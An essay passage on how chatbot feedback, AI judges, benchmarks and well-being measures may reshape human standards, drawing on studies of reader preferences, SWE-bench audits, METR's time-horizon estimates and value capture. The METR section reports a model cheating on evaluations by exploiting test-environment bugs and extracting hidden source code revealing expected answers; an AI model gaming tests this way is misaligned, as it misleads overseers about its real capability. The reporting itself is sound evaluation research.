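Studies of literary prose offer only indirect evidence. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three chatbots and writers from leading American writing programmes imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared a human passage with a machine one without knowing which was which.

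When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, 28 readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred the human prose, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 means no preference, and lower numbers favour the human writers). Among 516 college-educated general readers, the odds ratio was 1.82, in favour of the chatbots. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and both groups preferred its passages for quality, with estimated probabilities of 58% for the trained readers and 70% for the general readers.

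The general readers' preference may not mean that they had got used to chatbot prose. Nobody measured how much of it they had read, and they may always have liked smooth, familiar writing. They also barely agreed with each other about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, so they hardly had a shared taste that chatbots could have shaped. The trained readers agreed more, at 0.41. They also liked a passage less the more confidently detection software classified it as machine-written, although they had not seen the software's results.

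Readers without such training also rate machine prose lower when they are told a machine wrote it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) gave 556 people pairs of passages that told the same anecdote in a set style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other was by GPT-4. Participants chose the one that matched the style better. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

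The label swap made a difference of 13.7 points for identical texts. Some of that may reflect respect for Queneau, whose name was on the label, and the researchers tried more neutral labels only on AI judges. Still, the result suggests that many people resist adopting a chatbot's style as their standard when they know where it comes from. When a colleague sends them a chatbot's text under her own name, they don't know its source and so lack that protection.

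### Would a new standard reach the next reward model?

The clearest change researchers have measured is the rise in standards that the Arena votes suggest. A reward model trained only on comparisons would not reflect this change, because its predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. If people become harsher and both answers drop by a point, from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1, the gap stays the same.

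Developers would detect a change in what raters count as a good answer if they also asked them whether each answer was acceptable. Chen and colleagues warn that pooling these judgments from different years mixes different standards, because a rater in 2024 would reject some answers that a similar rater accepted in 2023.

A change in raters' taste, such as a new liking for headings, would also affect comparisons. Raters have had the chance to develop such tastes, since about nine in ten PRISM participants already described themselves as somewhat or very familiar with language models in late 2023.

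Specific instructions could also pass on a changed standard. In the PRISM data, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in every conversation would give length roughly zero weight. People's relative ratings of the surveyed qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. If a company's guidelines for raters change from "prefer the more helpful answer" to "prefer the answer with clear headings", the next reward model will probably reflect the new wording.

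The argument therefore lacks evidence for its central step. People reward features they never mention, and their standards change, but nobody seems to have shown that reading chatbot answers makes people want more of the features that reward models score highly.

### When a model does the judging

A rater may pass on a chatbot's judgement without changing her own. Almog and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of online workers used a language model to summarise texts they were supposed to summarise themselves. Developers can also replace the raters altogether, which saves time and money. When Almog and colleagues needed grades for several thousand picture captions, three graduate students cost $6,480 and worked an average of 54 hours, while ChatGPT cost $11.67 and required a day's work on a script.

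When models judge answers, the feedback loop between training and judgment no longer needs human readers. Training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model rate predictable writing more highly, using that model as a judge would reward the next model for writing predictably.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each family from the raw model through the stages of training that turn it into a chatbot. At every stage, the model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers measured a story's predictability by how much probability a model gave to each successive piece of it.

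Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected, but barely changed how the models judged stories. Measured by a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the raw model's for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. When the trained models were asked which of two stories was better, none showed an increase of even one percentage point in its estimated preference for the more predictable story. The data are consistent with increases of up to about 2.7 points on an average pair, or 5 on the pairs that differed most.

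This counts against the version of the loop in which training steadily narrows the judge's taste along with the writer's, but the judge may still have a fixed taste for predictable prose. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier studies of finished models in which judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did, and preferred typical AI style to human stories. The raw OLMo-2 model already leaned towards predictable stories, by about 2.5 points on an average pair. A judge with that lean could keep rewarding predictable prose even if the lean never grew. The experiment used only ten story prompts and two small families of models, and the judges that large companies use may behave differently.

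Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which they saw the two stories. When asked which story was "more creative", no trained judge could reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Human raters and trained judges both respond to length, so drift is more likely toward length than toward predictability.

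When passages had no labels, the 13 AI judges that Haverals and Martin tested showed no preference for machine prose, choosing GPT-4's 49.4% of the time. But swapping the labels moved their choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. If a developer used such a judge to train a model and told the judge where each text came from, the training would penalize AI authorship, whatever the text was like.

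### People who expect an AI to judge them

Assessment by AI may also change how people present themselves. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those expecting an AI said they would be more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those expecting a person.

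The effect also appeared when something was at stake. To qualify for a real pool of research participants, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each one described them. Those who believed an algorithm would assess them ranked the analytical attributes higher.

Another study included people who faced no assessment, which gives some idea of how people describe themselves when they have nothing to gain. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only candidates above a hypothetical cut-off of 6, 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one, so a modest shift in the average could change who gets a job.

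Participants adjusted because they believed that AI values analytical people, a belief the researchers challenged in two further experiments. The effect disappeared when people first wrote down reasons the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. When they wrote down a reason it might attend to emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as *less* analytical than people who expected a human.

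A short writing exercise is unlikely to have reversed anyone's idea of a good applicant. Participants were responding to what they thought the assessor wanted, which is reactivity and possibly gaming. Their own standard could change later if employers kept selecting analytical self-descriptions and applicants came to believe that being analytical makes someone a better applicant, but the studies did not follow participants long enough to test this.

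Almog and colleagues found similar effects on people's work. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a bonus for the best, and told some that ChatGPT would choose the winners and others that a graduate student would. Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on them. Their captions were 12% to 21% of a standard deviation worse than others of the same length, whether people or a model graded them. They also pasted in text almost twice as often, which suggests outside help. Companies use captions to train AI models, so habits that people adopt for a machine judge could end up in later models even if those people's idea of a good caption hasn't changed.

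### Differences between readers, models and tasks

Readers may differ too much to share a single standard that chatbots could change, but their separate standards could still move in the same direction. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the judgements of 101 people on 1,471 stories and found two broad groups. Mostly lay readers made up the first, which gave more weight to readability and varied language, while the second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes and feelings developed. If one reader's ideal level of confidence is 40 and another's is 60, both can rise by 10 and the two will disagree as much as before. On Chatbot Arena, votes became harsher in each of the seven most common languages.

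Personalisation could let each user keep a separate standard, but it barely improved predictions in the PRISM data. Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a participant would score higher. Adding information about that person improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11 points. People did differ consistently in how much they valued length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate such differences well. Systems with years of a user's history might do better, but they might also strengthen the feedback loop for that user, since a chatbot that learns she enjoys praise will give her more of it.

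Competition would limit convergence if rival chatbots reflected different ideas of a good answer. A user who moved between them could compare each one with the others, much as some raters could compare the chatbot with people who never used it because they kept talking to them. But rivals can share a style. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more familiar a story was to a trained model than to its raw version. The results for trained models from the two families were correlated, at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. Developers who compete for the same voters on the same leaderboard also have a reason to copy whatever wins.

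Checkable answers are the strongest limit on the loop. If a chatbot says that x = 4, a reader can put 4 back into the equation and see whether it works, however confident the chatbot sounds. Reward models' 95% accuracy on objective tasks also suggests that they preserve judgements of correctness much better than judgements of style. But most answers involve both, and the equation can't show whether the answer needed three paragraphs of explanation. OLMo-2's last stage of training used tasks with checkable answers, and its stories were about as predictable afterwards as before.

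## Whether benchmarks define what counts as AI capability

AI benchmarks could change the goal they measure, as chatbot ratings can, even though most benchmark tasks have checkable answers. It is clear whether a program passes its tests, but people who read the scores want to know whether the system that wrote the program is good at programming, and no test checks that directly. If researchers and investors come to think that being good at programming means getting a high score, the benchmark has become part of their standard. Some critics think this has happened, but the disputes of 2026 suggest that it mostly has not.

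### How a score comes to stand for an ability

Until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged progress mainly by peer review and theoretical agreement, according to a 2024 history by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson. After a collapse in funding, the American government steered researchers towards tasks of military and commercial interest, and compared their systems by accuracy on shared benchmark data. This made it much easier to see who was ahead, but Koch and Peterson think it also made it harder to justify exploratory work that raised no score.

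Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argued in 2020 that a method's success also affects which tests researchers value. As deep learning, which trains large neural networks, became dominant, researchers put more weight on evaluations that used large datasets and a lot of computing power. A method that learned well from a few hundred examples could still have scored poorly on those tests.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. Several of these describe the incentives behind benchmarks. Companies use scores to attract customers and investors, and one critic complains that AI is turning into a giant leaderboard, where publication depends on numbers and little else. Chance also affects which tests become standard. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, became the main test of image recognition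 after a 2010 competition was unexpectedly successful. One standard test image came from the centrefold of a 1972 issue of Playboy because somebody happened to walk in with the magazine.

A score can come to stand for "reasoning" without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 puzzles that she thinks require reasoning and puts "reasoning" in the dataset's name. A developer reports that its new model solves 85% of them. A journalist then writes that the model reasons better than its rivals, and an investor repeats this without having seen the puzzles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that evaluators themselves may confuse a criterion with the metric that stands for it. Evaluators who do this can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion.

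Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues raised it for AI in 2021, objecting above all to benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. They called it "dangerous and deceptive" to present any dataset as general-purpose, as Eriksson and colleagues report. Other researchers examined four benchmarks of fairness in language software and found that the designers had not defined what they meant by a stereotype.

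In another study from the review, software appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately. Most of the X-rays with collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the software had learned to look for the drain. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The software's earlier high score did not lead anyone to change the definition of a collapsed lung to include having a drain.

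*Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis by Johnson (2026), goes further, arguing that measuring instruments help constitute what people observe and that benchmarks "shape what models appear to be". In one of her tests, Google's LaMDA model gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used the word "important" or "unimportant". An evaluator who chooses one wording therefore helps produce the values she reports. This seems true of the test result, but it is a reason to distrust a test that uses only one wording. Someone who defined the model's values by that test would have no such reason to distrust it.

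Laws can give a score a constitutive role in the strict sense. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions, and Eriksson and colleagues expect them to be very important when officials classify general-purpose models as posing a systemic risk. If officials adopted a cut-off score, every model above it would have that legal status because of its score, just as a hospital with a 30-day average was a "priority hospital". Being "state of the art" on a benchmark is a similar status, since it means having the best score, but neither status makes a model capable.

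### Benchmarks that turned out to be broken

In 2026, people discovered more than once that a coding benchmark measured coding ability badly. They could not have discovered this if "coding ability" simply meant a high score on the benchmark.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests AI systems on real problems from 12 open-source software projects. Each system is given a report of a problem and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests taken from the change human programmers made at the time. Many of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them and kept 500. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual measure of progress in AI programming.

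By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

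- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix did not need. One required a function with the name `get_annotation`, which the report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the report. One report described a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve those fairly, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have had little left to gain.

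The auditors also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included the software version that had introduced a setting that the tests required but the report left out. OpenAI also probed models from Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

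These models resemble the pupils whose test happened to cover the chapters they had revised the night before. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected real-world ability, and it stopped reporting them. Someone who treated the score as the whole standard would have concluded instead that GPT-5.2 had become a better programmer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

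OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review of these by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

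If that estimate is right, a system that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. The best system scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks probably had tests that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Others may have required a lucky guess or a memorized answer.

Mathematics has the clearest outside standard. FrontierMath is a set of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Errors had therefore affected 42% of the set. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a digital agency, reports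 that scores rose on the corrected set while the order of the models stayed much the same. A bad answer key can make every model's score wrong but leave the ranking roughly right, as the "under review" list would for hospitals if they all used it equally.

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong even if everyone marks by it faithfully, just as the verdict in Rawls's example of a criminal trial can be wrong even if the law is followed. This is good evidence that people who work on benchmarks still distinguish the score from the ability.

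However, the auditors had a stake in the results. OpenAI builds some of the systems that these benchmarks compare, funded FrontierMath, and has exclusive access to part of it. AI systems did some of the checking in two of the three cases, although the human engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro were harsher than the AI agents.

A more serious limitation is that both coding audits mainly checked whether the tests matched the task description. A benchmark could lead someone to think of programming as fixing well-described faults one at a time, and to forget that it also involves noticing when a feature should not exist. She could still reject every unfair test. The benchmark would have changed her standard without its score becoming part of it, as happened to the parents who came to care more about arithmetic. Finding that a benchmark is broken therefore rules out only the claim that its score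 has become the whole standard.

### A theory of what the score measures

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, attribute many of these problems to evaluators who report a score without saying what capability they think it shows. Someone testing software that detects a rare disease knows it should catch the disease and avoid false alarms. But a single question in a broad benchmark may require factual recall, language skills and several kinds of reasoning, so nobody can tell which of them a higher score reflects. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to start with an explicit theory of capability, as designers of tests for people often do, and they describe five such theories.

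Nearly every benchmark assumes the simplest one. It treats a result φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε.

Averaging over many questions removes most of the error, and every question counts equally.

Designers of many standardised exams use *item response theory*, in which some questions can count more than others. The probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is now the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose two questions both have b = 0, but a is 3 for one and 1 for the other. If system A answers only the sharper question correctly and system B only the other, both score 50%, but the best estimate of ability is about 0.45 for A and −0.45 for B.

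Another theory treats capability as a list of separate skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. A system with both skills might still slip 10% of the time, and one missing either skill might guess correctly 20% of the time. An evaluator who starts at even odds should then be about 82% confident, after one correct answer, that the system has both skills. The remaining two theories add information about which skills depend on others and how long an answer takes.

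All five come from the study of people, and they assume that errors are random. Jo and Wilson point out that an AI system's errors often aren't. Rewording a question or changing the surrounding software can push its results consistently in one direction. They therefore add terms to the simplest theory:

φ = θ + s + r + g + ε,

where s is the effect of the wording, r the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and g the effect of context, such as the instructions that come before a question. A benchmark that words each question in only one way cannot separate s from θ.

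They don't think any theory is best for every purpose. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state and defend their assumptions. This would help prevent the confusion that Carro and colleagues describe, because it gives the ability a symbol of its own. The card would also show readers that evaluators had chosen a theory, but the choice would still involve convention. Systems A and B have equal ability under one theory and unequal ability under another, and evaluators cannot decide which theory to use from the systems' answers alone.

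### Cheating and METR's time horizon

In June 2026, a choice of this kind changed one result by a factor of more than 20. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

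| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The way METR scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 67% if it leaves those attempts out, and 80% if it counts cheating as success. The first rate suggests a time horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

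METR's standard rule is to score cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 an estimate of 11.3 hours. The news site Transformer notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that this is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. But METR did not endorse that figure, or the ones it got by counting cheating as success and by leaving out the attempts that involved cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out discards all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

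METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI. So METR has a concept of capability that doesn't depend on its own time horizon measure, though its evidence came partly from other benchmarks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

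Whether stealing an answer counts as a success also depends on why someone wants to know. An employer who needs a working program should count it as a failure, but a security officer who wants to know what the model could do inside a computer network may be most interested in those attempts. The two could agree about everything the model did and still reasonably want different scores.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

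The other dispute had two clearer sides. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with humans. The ARC Prize Foundation runs it to measure how far AI still is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

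A model plays these games through a *harness*, software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize used one plain harness for every company so that comparisons would be fair and weaknesses easy to see. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this harness was itself causing failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest parts of the game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, as it does in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

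When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. Across the model's six reasoning effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other.

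OpenAI cited the 99.9% in its launch announcement and said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, found that many reports had compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

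Neither side disputes either score, and ARC Prize now publishes both. The two sides weigh the scores differently because OpenAI wants to measure the model together with the memory its customers will use, while ARC Prize uses its standard harness to compare models under identical conditions. OpenAI has a point, because a chess player who had to forget her plans after every move and rely on whatever notes she had made would play far below her normal strength. But if every company supplied its own harness, a buyer could not tell whether a better score came from the model or the software around it. The harness would belong to the context term g in Jo and Wilson's equation, which could be either subtracted as a distortion or counted as part of the ability.

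ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This comes close to making a result on one particular test part of the standard for AGI, though ARC Prize does not think such a result would be enough.

"Human level" also depends on whether the standard is a perfect score or the average person's score. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Astra's 62.7% comes from a different, partly secret set. If the two sets are about equally hard, Astra did better than the average tester even with the standard harness, but much worse than a perfect score.

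### Whether "intelligence" and "AGI" have changed their meaning

AI researchers have never agreed on one meaning of intelligence that benchmarks could change. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name did not define intelligence, and that a later collection lists about 70 definitions. Researchers instead judged machines by particular abilities, such as solving problems or using language. Their idea of intelligence shifted as machines succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard.

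In AI, a test tends to stop being part of the standard once machines do well on it, because people decide that it never required much intelligence. This is the reverse of what happened at the imaginary school, where high scores became part of the standard. In the earlier formula, w, the weight people give to the measured result, falls as M rises. The argument did not end when OpenAI announced scores of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, though it should have if these benchmarks had defined intelligence. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and began to plan tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

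Benchmarks may have had the subtler effect of leading people to think of capability as whatever can be scored, since people usually replace a saturated test with another set of scorable tasks. Eriksson and colleagues cite a comparison of medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI, which found no benchmarks for the most urgent tasks. But researchers may neglect a task because it is hard to score and still agree that it matters. OpenAI points to GDPval, a newer evaluation in which specialists write the tasks and trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole.

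When people raise the standard for machine intelligence, it can be hard to tell whether they have learned something or are protecting a conclusion. Suppose a critic said in 2025 that a machine able to learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people would be generally intelligent. After Astra's results, he adds that it must also be able to run a small business for a year. If he added this requirement only because Astra passed, he is protecting his conclusion. But he may have learned that a system can master games with fixed rules and still go wrong when its aims are vague. In that case he can describe the failures that changed his mind, and he should apply the new requirement to people as well.

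ARC Prize does fairly well by this test. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI, so the caveat predates Astra's results. Its reason, that the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world often doesn't, was also true before any model played them. ARC Prize also reported that one of its own forecasts had failed. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, but with the second harness Astra needed fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels.

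As a foundation that writes tests, ARC Prize has an interest in always having another gap to measure. Under its definition of AGI, there would be nothing left to test if nobody could find a skill that people learn more efficiently than the machine does. That definition would be easier to trust if ARC Prize also said in advance which results would persuade it that this point had come.

People can also move a goal the other way, by dropping a requirement that a favoured system has failed to meet. OpenAI published its objection to the standard harness about five weeks before it released Astra, so it did not make up the objection to explain away the 62.7%. But it examined the harness only because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly.

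## Measures of well-being and the idea of a good life

A clear number can strongly influence someone who wonders whether her life is going well, because what she wants from life may be hard to put into words. She also has less to check the number against than people who disagree about a benchmark, since they can watch the AI system at work outside the test.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how this happens. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device presents her with a simpler version of them, usually a number. The number then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life, and she uses it without adapting it. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that "the simplified version takes over".

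Nguyen's first example is a relative's holiday in Europe with two old friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had no measure of the opera's value comparable to their step count.

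### How a step count takes over

Suppose Ruth buys a step counter because thirty years at a desk have left her stiff and clumsy, and she wants to enjoy moving again. She sets a target of 10,000 steps a day. The counter does not record her Tuesday swims with a friend. In the first month she goes swimming even when she has taken only 6,000 steps. By spring she spends Tuesday evenings walking round the block instead, and she has stopped ringing her friend.

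As Nguyen points out, people need simple rules for daily use, and a target of 10,000 steps can be a good one. Aiming at it is not yet value capture. Ruth is still in charge of the target if she asks herself every few months whether she feels less stiff and enjoys moving more, and would change it if the answer were no. She loses that control if she no longer asks, or if she answers by looking up her average step count.

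Nguyen distinguishes wholesale capture, where Ruth would say that fitness simply is a high step count, from application capture, where she still sincerely says that she wants to enjoy moving but judges each week by its steps. In the earlier formula, the weight w that she gives to the measured result is zero when she describes her values and close to one when she applies them. A survey of what people value would miss application capture. Application capture also weakens an argument about the law schools, because a dean could sincerely sign a letter against the rankings and still judge each year's intake by its median test score.

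Ruth's reaction to an inflated step count would be better evidence of what she values than a survey would. If the counter adds 3,000 steps during a bumpy bus ride, she may be annoyed because she wanted to have walked. But if she knows about the error and still counts the day as a success, the number itself has become part of her standard.

Nguyen's evidence about step counters is anecdotal. For example, many people have told him that they put on a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten about that goal. He considers value capture well documented elsewhere, especially among prospective law students. Espeland and Sauder studied these students' online discussions, and most of the students seemed to care about rank directly. The discussions are better evidence than application figures, though people who discuss law schools online may care more about rank than other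 applicants do.

Experiments on self-tracking support part of his account. In six experiments published in 2016, the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin found that measuring an activity such as walking or reading led people to do more of it but could make them enjoy it less, a loss the count does not record. Counting seemed to make a pleasant activity feel like work, and people could become less inclined to continue. But a loss of enjoyment doesn't show that they had come to value the count for itself. To test that, researchers could give all participants the same wristband, hide the number from half of them for a year, and see which group gives up more swimming.

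### Why consent does not remove the harm

Ruth chose the counter to motivate herself, so it is not obvious what she could complain about. Nguyen's main answer is that the value she has adopted probably fits her badly. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how their lives go while they pursue them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and did them with as much control as he could, which left him happy and rested. A person who has adopted a number as it stands cannot adjust their goal in this way.

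Institutions need numbers that nobody can adjust. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the place could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up, but the total doesn't show how many families the land can feed. Similarly, a teacher can use written comments to tell a future nurse one thing and a future lawyer another. Grades can't be tailored this way, but an admissions officer can sort thousands of applicants by their grade averages in a few seconds.

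Nguyen is less certain that value capture harms autonomy in itself. In the paper's abstract, he calls deliberation about one's values "a core process of our autonomy and self-governance", and he says that the captured person outsources it. He compares her consent to clicking "agree" on a software licence, which she can accept or refuse but not change. Yet he says in a note that he is most undecided about this argument. He gave up an earlier version of the paper that relied on it, because even people who are as autonomous as anyone can be get many of their values from others. He kept the argument that controlling the details of one's values leads to values that fit better. A person's consent does not answer this argument, because she can agree to a value that fits her badly.

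Clear measures also help people do what they already wanted to. Ruth may have spent ten years meaning to exercise and started only when she had a target. Groups need targets even more. When Nguyen and his colleagues campaigned to protect the humanities at their university, they settled on 5% more academic posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to ask for creative work, but nobody could have tracked that over the years as representatives came and went. He accepts that shared targets are worth their drawbacks in vaccination or climate policy, and suggests that people reserve them for shared projects and set their own standards elsewhere.

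Another difficulty is that Nguyen's argument relies on people using their feelings to judge whether a value fits. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient who trusts the monitor will do better than one who goes by how she feels. His argument is much stronger for climbing, friendship and swimming on Tuesdays, because a large part of the point of these activities is how they feel.

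### Choosing a scale means taking a position

Measures of well-being raise this problem for a person's whole life. Suppose Tom, who is 71, has bad hips and has hardly left his flat for six years. He has learned to expect little. When a researcher asks how satisfied he is with his life, from 0 to 10, he says 9. Then he has an operation, walks without pain, joins a choir and makes friends there. He also realises how much he had been missing, and now he says 7.

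Another researcher uses a list of functionings, the economist Amartya Sen's term for the things a person manages to do or be. Her list has six items: being well fed, having shelter, being in good health, getting about, taking part in the life of the community, and continuing to learn. Tom had the first two before the operation and now has the first five.

| | Before the operation | After it |
|---|---|---|
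| Life satisfaction | 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Functionings | 2 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 |

The first researcher will report that the operation lowered Tom's well-being, and the second will report that the operation raised it. Both have recorded the facts correctly, and more facts about Tom would not resolve their disagreement. Someone who prefers the satisfaction question can say that outsiders should not overrule Tom about his own life, while someone who prefers the list can say that he was satisfied only because he had stopped hoping.

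The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls statements such as "the operation raised his well-being" mixed claims. They are empirical, because researchers test them against data, but they also depend on a value judgement about what well-being is. Anyone who chooses a well-being scale therefore takes a position on what a good life is. Alexandrova still thinks well-being can be studied scientifically, but she wants researchers to state their value judgements openly and discuss them with the people whose lives they study. Published averages rarely come with that discussion, so readers can adopt the judgement without noticing it.

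Another reason well-being is open to capture is that a person's opinion of her life may be part of how well it is going. By contrast, an options trader can lose money however firmly he believes in a formula. If Ruth comes to care about steps above all and reaches 10,000 every day, she may well report being more satisfied. A satisfaction scale would then record her capture as an improvement, while a list of goods that included friendship would record a loss. Nguyen concedes that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic. To say that Ruth is worse off, he needs an account of well-being that goes beyond her satisfaction with her steps. He appeals to flourishing or, for readers who find that word too vague, to an engaged and emotionally positive life. If Ruth is cheerful and doesn't miss the swimming, his argument gives little reason to think she is worse off.

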